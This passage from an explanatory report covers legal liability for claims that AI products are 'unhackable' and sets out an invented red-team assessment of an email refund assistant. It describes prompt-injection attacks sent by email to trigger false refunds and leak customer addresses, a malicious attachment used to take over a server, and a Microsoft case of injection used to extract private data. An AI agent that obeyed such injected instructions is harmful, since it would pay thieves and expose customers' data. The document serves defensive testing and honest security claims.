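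The FTC accused Tapplock of deception in 2020. The agency quoted its consumer protection director, Andrew Smith, as saying the company had "failed to even test" whether its security claim was true. Rollins and Kadish point out in *FTC Settles with Company Over Alleged Deceptive Security Practices* that the case arose from flaws researchers had demonstrated, not from a data breach. A builder could therefore face FTC action over a security claim before any customer has been harmed.

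The FTC's complaint against Tapplock had two counts: falsely describing its locks as secure, and falsely claiming to take reasonable precautions with users' data. The FTC treated the word "unbreakable" as evidence of what customers were led to believe, but did not argue that one successful attack of any kind would make the word unlawful. Because the flaws were basic and cheap to avoid, the case is a weaker precedent against a builder who tested carefully and whose system was broken by an expert with a new technique, although that builder's categorical claim would be just as false.

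Tapplock settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC voted 5–0 to finalise the settlement, which required Tapplock to have a security programme and an outside assessment every two years, and prohibited it from misrepresenting its security.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to pick out weapons. More than 800 American schools had them when the FTC brought a case against the company in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and as more accurate than metal detectors.

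In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. One such miss is enough to refute the claim about all weapons. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If half of all harmless entrants set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 unarmed students has to stop 500 of them every morning. Evolv's scanner had the same problem as the filters that blocked attacks on AgentDojo but also disrupted ordinary work, because improving one advertised figure could make the other worse.

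The complaint's second count is especially relevant to audits. Evolv had advertised a test report from a sports-security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). A builder that chooses a red team's attacks or edits its results runs a similar risk if it publishes the report without disclosing this.

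A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. If a builder were under a similar order, a static test would probably be poor support for a broad claim about prompt injection, because adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that passed static tests.

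The order let certain schools cancel their contracts, but excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying or had bought 15 or more scanners. It gave schools no refunds. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court has limited the part of the law that the FTC used here to preventing present and future violations.

### Actions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the FTC finalised an order against GoDaddy, a web hosting company that had advertised "award-winning security". The FTC alleged that the company did not use multi-factor authentication or monitor for threats, and that several breaches followed. The order bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security or its compliance with any security programme run by a government, an industry body or a standards organisation. Falsely advertising an ISO certificate would therefore violate the order.

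Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC investigated and found it was 53% accurate, according to the law firm Benesch. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold small businesses an AI service that supposedly chose advertising targets by listening to people's conversations. The FTC alleged that they were really reselling email lists.

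These cases fit the policy described in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). Under the Trump administration, the FTC has reduced enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, it accepted that a wrong output does not by itself break the law, but said that misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are may do so. By the same reasoning, a builder would not be liable merely because an injection succeeded, but could be if it had misled customers about how often that happens.

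None of these cases was about a claim that an AI product could not be hacked. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported that the agency declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers security claims.

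### The European Union's duties

EU law regulates the product as well as the advertisement. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The security measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not name prompt injection, but the second category is broad enough to include much of it.

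Article 13 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell customers what level of cybersecurity it has tested and which foreseeable circumstances could lower that level. A provider who wrote "unhackable" in that disclosure would be leaving out the required information.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. The shop's assistant only answers complaints and makes refunds, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk.

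The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. Based on a risk assessment, manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A flaw does not break this rule if nobody has found it yet or if an attacker could not use it in practice. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities discovered during a support period, which is normally at least five years.

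This rule applies from 11 December 2027. A duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act covers an app that the builder supplies to the shop and any online processing that the builder designed for the app. It generally does not cover a service that customers reach only through a website.

The Act does not settle how its rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to prompt injection. If language models' well-known susceptibility to prompt injection counts as such a vulnerability, no product that contains a language model could comply. It would be more workable to assess the whole product, so that an email attack that produces a $5,000 refund would count, but one that only adds a flower's name to a reply would not. Regulators and courts have not yet chosen between such readings.

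### Who is responsible, the builder or the supplier

A builder who rents a model remains responsible for its own advertising. A company that supplies deceptive marketing to another business can also be liable under American law. In the Cox case, the FTC charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers, which DLA Piper (2026) notes is a traditional use of the doctrine. A model supplier that gave builders a brochure promising immunity to prompt injection might face the same charge.

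In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. It objected to holding a toolmaker liable merely because somebody might misuse the tool. The FTC is therefore unlikely to hold a model supplier responsible if the supplier makes careful claims in its system card and a builder turns them into "unhackable".

Under the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system under its own name has to meet Article 15, even if it rents the model. Since August 2025, model suppliers have had to give builders documentation on the model's capabilities and limits, and suppliers of the most powerful models have also had to carry out adversarial tests and protect the model from theft. For high-risk systems, the builder and its suppliers need a written agreement about the information and technical access the builder requires.

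Contracts usually leave most of the financial risk with the builder. Suppliers' standard terms typically disclaim any promise that the service is free of errors, make the customer responsible for checking outputs, and cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees for the previous twelve months. If a builder pays $1,500 a month for its model, that cap is $18,000. If a thief then obtained a hundred false refunds of $500, the builder would lose $50,000 and could recover at most $18,000 from the supplier, even if it proved that the supplier had broken the contract. It probably could not prove that, because the supplier would not have promised that the model resists injection.

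The shop, in turn, depends on its contract with the builder. That contract may contain a similar cap and a clause excluding earlier advertisements from the agreement. A shop that bought the assistant because it was advertised as "unhackable" should ask the builder to put a specific promise in the contract, such as repaying the shop for any refund above $500.

### What an auditor of the builder cannot verify

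A SOC 2 report can handle suppliers in one of two ways. Under the *carve-out* method, the builder's report names the supplier's services and lists the controls the builder assumes the supplier has, but the auditor does not examine the supplier's controls. A reader who sees only that the auditor found no problems could miss that the audit excluded the model. Under the *inclusive* method, the auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation.

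| Matter | What the auditor can examine at the builder | What needs access to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version named in the builder's requests | Whether the supplier runs that version unaltered |
| Training data | The supplier's published description | Where the data came from and whether anyone poisoned it |
| Filters | Their effect on sample requests | Their rules, and when the supplier changes them |
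| Customers' emails | The contract's terms on storage and use | Who reads them and when the supplier deletes them |
| Refund limit | The code, its settings and the payment records | Nothing |

The auditor can read the supplier's own SOC 2 report, if the supplier will share it. The report is useful evidence about staff access and the handling of stored emails, but it may carve out the supplier's cloud company in the same way. It also does not show that the model is free of backdoors, which an auditor has no reliable way to establish even with full access to the model.

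## Assessing one claim from start to finish

Suppose the shop is about to buy the email assistant, which its seller advertises as "unhackable", and hires an independent assessor to test the claim. The assessor cannot inspect the hosted model, but can attack the product and examine the code around the model. The assistant, the tests and the results are invented, but the method comes from Microsoft's red team, the UK AI Security Institute and OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers.

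### What the word covers

The assessor first asks the seller what an attacker supposedly cannot do. When pressed, the seller says that no stranger can use the assistant to steal money or customers' data, a claim specific enough to test.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. Drawing on more than 80 red-teaming operations at Microsoft, they think this approach produces more useful findings than starting from a list of attacks.

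A test of the wrong thing can mislead a buyer. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that has to choose between testing its locks and testing whether its staff can be deceived. It has to choose because testers need lockpicks to try the doors, and employees who notice the lockpicks will be on their guard. If the bank is mainly worried about deception, a good report on its locks gives it a false sense of security. A report on whether the shop's assistant can be made to write insults would falsely reassure the shop in the same way.

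### The threat model

Bullwinkel and colleagues divide an attack into five parts, which the assessor fills in for the shop.

| Part | Meaning | The shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test | Version 2.0, with its hosted model, filters, library and refund tool |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | Someone who can email the shop, buy from it and practise on another copy |
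| Techniques | What the actor does | Prompt injection in emails, attachments and delivery notes; malicious files |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model may obey a stranger, and the refund tool pays any card the model names |
| Impact | The resulting harm | A false refund, or disclosure of another customer's address |

The actor could also be an honest customer whose muddled email leads the assistant to refund the wrong order, and the shop would lose just as much money.

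The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state their assumptions and which attackers they have in mind. The institute wrote this for model suppliers that want to prevent misuse, but the advice also suits a builder. Here the assessor assumes that the attacker knows how the product works but has none of the shop's or builder's passwords.

### Components and suppliers

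The assessor next asks which of the assistant's eight parts, from incoming email to the servers, could cause each harm. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models is a useful checklist, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives it in order. The third entry, excessive agency, means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, such as a refund tool that will pay any card. The entry on supply chains applies to the gateway library, and the entry on "unbounded consumption" applies to a flood of emails that runs up the builder's bill for the model.

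The list's ranking is weaker evidence about the shop's own risk. Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not be in the top ten if OWASP had counted only incidents. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but the count could also be low because the threat is smaller or because thefts went unnoticed.

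The assessor cannot access the model's training data or the supplier's servers, so records both as untested. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* treats such gaps as findings to be reported.

### Success, access and budget

The assessor defines success before anyone sends an attack, so that nobody can redefine it afterwards. A refund attack succeeds if the payment records show a refund that the shop's policy forbids. A data attack succeeds if a reply contains another customer's address. An attempt is one email sent to a fresh copy of the assistant, and every email counts, including early drafts that failed.

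As the OWASP AI Exchange recommends, the testers get the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as customers. Their emails go through a real mailbox and the same filters as a customer's. They can also read the builder's instructions and see every tool call. The test uses fake customers and fake money.

The assessor, the builder and the shop agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when they must stop and whom they should call if something breaks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt such formal rules of engagement from conventional cybersecurity. The agreement matters here because the builder cannot authorize attacks on its model supplier or payment company.

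The budget is three weeks and 400 adaptive emails for each of the two goals. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing testers. The warning signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of "complete coverage", and tests that cover the model's text but not its tool calls. The assessor chooses the attacks and publishes all the results, so the seller cannot shape the test in the way the FTC alleged Evolv did.

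### Testing by email

The testers first send 200 honest emails, and the assistant handles 184 correctly. They also confirm that the refund tool rejects a request for $501 when nobody is attacking it. Without this check, they could not tell whether an attacker had defeated the control or it had never worked.

They then run a static test with 500 known attack emails, adapted to mention orders and refunds. None succeeds, so a seller could advertise a 0% attack success rate at this point.

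In the adaptive test, a program sends 300 emails and four people send 100, all trying to get a refund sent to a card that the tester controls. Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team use such a program, PyRIT, to try far more attacks than people could by hand, but they still rely on people to plan attacks that combine several weaknesses. In one operation, they used prompt injection to discover a product's internal functions and then to generate a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data.

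The program and the human testers each obtain one false refund. Two successes in 400 attempts is an attack success rate of 0.5%. If the shop received 1,000 hostile emails a month, it could expect about five successes, and at $500 each it would lose up to

1,000 × 0.005 × $500 = $2,500

a month. This estimate is very uncertain. With two successes in 400 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the monthly loss could be as high as $9,000. The attempts were not independent either, because the testers learned from their failures.

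The estimate also assumes that the 1,000 emails come from attackers who are still searching for a method. A model's responses to the same email vary, so the testers send each successful email another 20 times. One works 14 times and the other works three times. A thief who sent the more successful email 1,000 times could expect about 700 refunds, or $350,000, if nobody at the shop intervened.

In another 400 adaptive attempts, the testers try to obtain customers' addresses. Four succeed.

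### Testing the ordinary software

The testers also send 300 requests straight to the refund tool, as though an attacker controlled the model. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends this kind of test. The tool correctly rejects every request above $500, but it sends money to any card number it is given and sometimes refunds an order twice when two requests arrive together.

Other faults have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI product for processing video and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens, a flaw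 that training the model would not fix.

The shop's assistant has a fault like the one in the video product. It opens attachments with an outdated library, on the same server that stores the password for the payment company. A tester uses a malicious attachment to take control of a test copy of that server. The tester could then have made refunds of any size. The seller's claim that no stranger can steal money is therefore false, even if the model never follows instructions in a malicious email.

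### Repairs and a second test

The builder could train the model on the two successful emails, but a reworded version might still work. The builder could instead limit what the model can do, as Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's list, recommends in an OWASP announcement (2026). He also recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

The builder chooses to change the code and releases version 2.1. The model can now send the refund tool only an order number and an amount. The tool looks up the order with the payment company and pays only if it finds a completed payment that nobody has refunded. It sends the money to the original payment method. The builder also moves the tool and its password to a separate server, updates the attachment library, and requires staff approval once automatic refunds reach $1,000 in a day.

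The testers replay the two successful emails, repeat the direct requests to the tool, and rerun all the adaptive tests because the attackers' best approach may have changed.

| Harm | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card that did not pay for the order | 2 in 400 emails | 0 in 400, and the code forbids it |
| False refund to the card that did pay | 0 in 400 emails | 3 in 400 |
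| Another customer's address in a reply | 4 in 400 emails | 5 in 400 |
| Two refunds for one order | Sometimes | None in repeated direct requests |
| Unlimited refunds by an intruder on the main server | Possible | Blocked by the separate refund server |

Strangers who have bought nothing can no longer get refunds. But the model is no better at resisting attacks, and false refunds are still possible. With version 2.0, the testers had no reason to try to get a refund sent to someone else's card, because they could send the money to their own.

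Three successes in 400 attempts is 0.75%. At that rate, 1,000 hostile emails would cost the shop up to $3,750 a month, more than the estimate before the repair. The difference between two successes and three could easily be chance. More importantly, strangers no longer profit, so the shop has less reason to expect 1,000 hostile emails. A dishonest customer can still get a refund for goods that arrived intact, but only once per order, and the shop knows where it sent the goods. A vandal can make the shop refund other people's orders until the total reaches the daily limit.

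The limit works only if staff examine the refunds they approve. The testers could check whether they do by creating a backlog of requests on a busy afternoon and including some false ones.

The assistant now handles 181 of the 200 honest emails correctly, down from 184. In the three additional failures, the customer had closed the original card, so staff have to arrange the refund. The builder has put off fixing the disclosure of addresses until the next version, which will look up only orders placed from the sender's own email address and reply only to that address.

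### Criticism of red teaming

In February 2025 DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas, published its first *Hackers' Almanack*, with a section headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Sven Cattell, who ran the conference's public exercises in attacking language models, wrote the section's main text. Nearly 500 people took part in the 2024 exercise, and 48 of them earned a total of $7,850 in bounties. *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the heading's judgement to Cattell, but his own text is milder. He thinks the focus on red teaming misses "the forest for the trees".

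Cattell's objections are partly practical. No company can test every input, so its testers will always overlook some cases. Suppliers' documents also do not specify what a model is supposed to do, so testers have no standard for deciding what counts as a flaw. He wants developers to begin with the permitted uses and restrictions, and to set up programmes for outsiders to report flaws, as software companies do. The almanack's editors add that "a collection of great hacks" has not made systems secure. They want companies to design secure products rather than repeatedly break and patch them.

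Similar doubts were already common. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red teaming is valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reported from the same DEF CON exercise that it was still unclear how to red-team a system and how much safer doing so can make it.

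Microsoft's team published its lessons on the same problem a month before the almanack. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. They propose repeating the cycle of attack and repair until an attack costs more than the attacker can gain from it. Cattell has a very similar goal, which is to make a successful attack "expensive and short lived". Buffer overflows, the type of flaw that Litchfield found in Oracle's software, still exist, but better design has largely brought them under control. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the same to happen with prompt injection, though buffer overflows had remedies that may not exist for language models.

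Version 2.0 of the assistant fails the test of cost. The red team needed an average of 200 emails for each success, and an attacker can use a rented model to write 200 emails for much less than $500. Version 2.1 passes the test when the attackers are strangers, because they gain nothing however cheap the attack is, but it fails when they are dishonest customers.

In response, *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that testers should put product specifications and realistic threat models first, and test whole systems more than models alone. This would address Cattell's complaint about missing specifications, and it is much easier for a refund assistant than for a general-purpose model. Bozdemir, in *DEF CON 33*, reports that speakers at the next year's conference had moved on to making red teaming repeatable and tying it to real risks. Her employer, HackerOne, sells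 such tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

No reform would let testers try every input, but that matters much less for the limit on where refunds can go, because testers can examine the code that enforces it. For everything else, the builder needs the reporting programme that Cattell recommends, with an address for reports and a promise not to sue people who follow the programme's rules.

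### An assurance case

If a report only lists successful and failed attacks, the shop has to work out for itself whether it can trust the product. An assurance case is a written argument that connects the evidence to a specific claim. It states the claim, the reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason and the conditions under which the argument no longer holds. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

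*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. A control argument is that safeguards prevent the harm, whatever the model can do. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. A seller that promises its model will ignore every malicious email is making a trustworthiness argument, but it lacks the evidence about the model that such an argument requires. The assessor can make a control argument for the refund limits.

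| Part | Assurance case for version 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody whose only access is email can make the assistant refund more than $500 on an order, or pay anything but the order's original payment method |
| Argument | The assistant can pay refunds only through the refund server, which accepts just an order number and an amount. The server takes the payment method from the payment company and checks the limit itself, so neither the model nor an intruder on the main server can change them |
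| Evidence | A review of the refund server's code and settings; 300 direct requests with no forbidden payment; 400 adaptive emails with no refund to another card; an attempt to reach the refund server's password from the main server, which failed |
| Conditions that void it | A change to the refund server, its settings or the payment company's connection; a new way for the assistant to make payments; a confirmed counterexample; the expiry date |

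Writing out the argument makes its gaps easier to find. For example, employees can also issue refunds by logging in to the payment company's website, and an attacker could trick one of them into doing so by email. The claim covers only what the assistant does, so it would still be true, but the shop would lose money.

The false refunds that remain need a different kind of claim, because no code prevents them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defends the claim that the expected harm from a model, with its safeguards, stays below a chosen threshold. Members of a red team try to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests each person gets fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as banning accounts. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations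 actionable* explains that the results go into a model of how far the safeguards would deter real attackers, and that developers should keep estimating the risk after release, for instance through a bounty for jailbreaks.

Suppose the shop can tolerate $5,000 a month in false refunds. The estimate of $3,750 is below that, but with only three successes the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%, which would mean losses of $11,000. So the evidence is too weak to support the claim that losses will stay below $5,000. The shop could pay for more tests or lower the limit to $200 per order, which would cut the upper figure to $4,400. Here the shop keeps the $500 limit and accepts the risk, and the assessor records that decision.

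A new hosted model would invalidate the measured rates of false refunds and disclosed addresses, but not the argument for the refund limits, so the assessor's report states separate conditions for each. It also lists what nobody tested. The builder privately receives the successful emails and the number of times each one worked, so it can replay the emails on later versions.

### The seller's sentence, rewritten

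The advertisement said, "Our email assistant is unhackable." On the evidence from these invented tests, the seller could replace it with this:

> Until 30 June 2027, nobody whose only access is email can make version 2.1 of our assistant refund more than $500 on an order or send a refund anywhere except the order's original payment method. This promise ends early if we change the refund system or confirm a counterexample. It does not cover stolen passwords or attacks on our suppliers. Hostile emails can still make the assistant issue false refunds to the original payment method (3 of 400 adaptive attempts in our latest test) and reveal other customers' addresses (5 of 400). Automatic refunds stop at $1,000 a day unless your staff approve more. The test figures apply only to the model and filters named in our report, and we will withdraw them if either changes.
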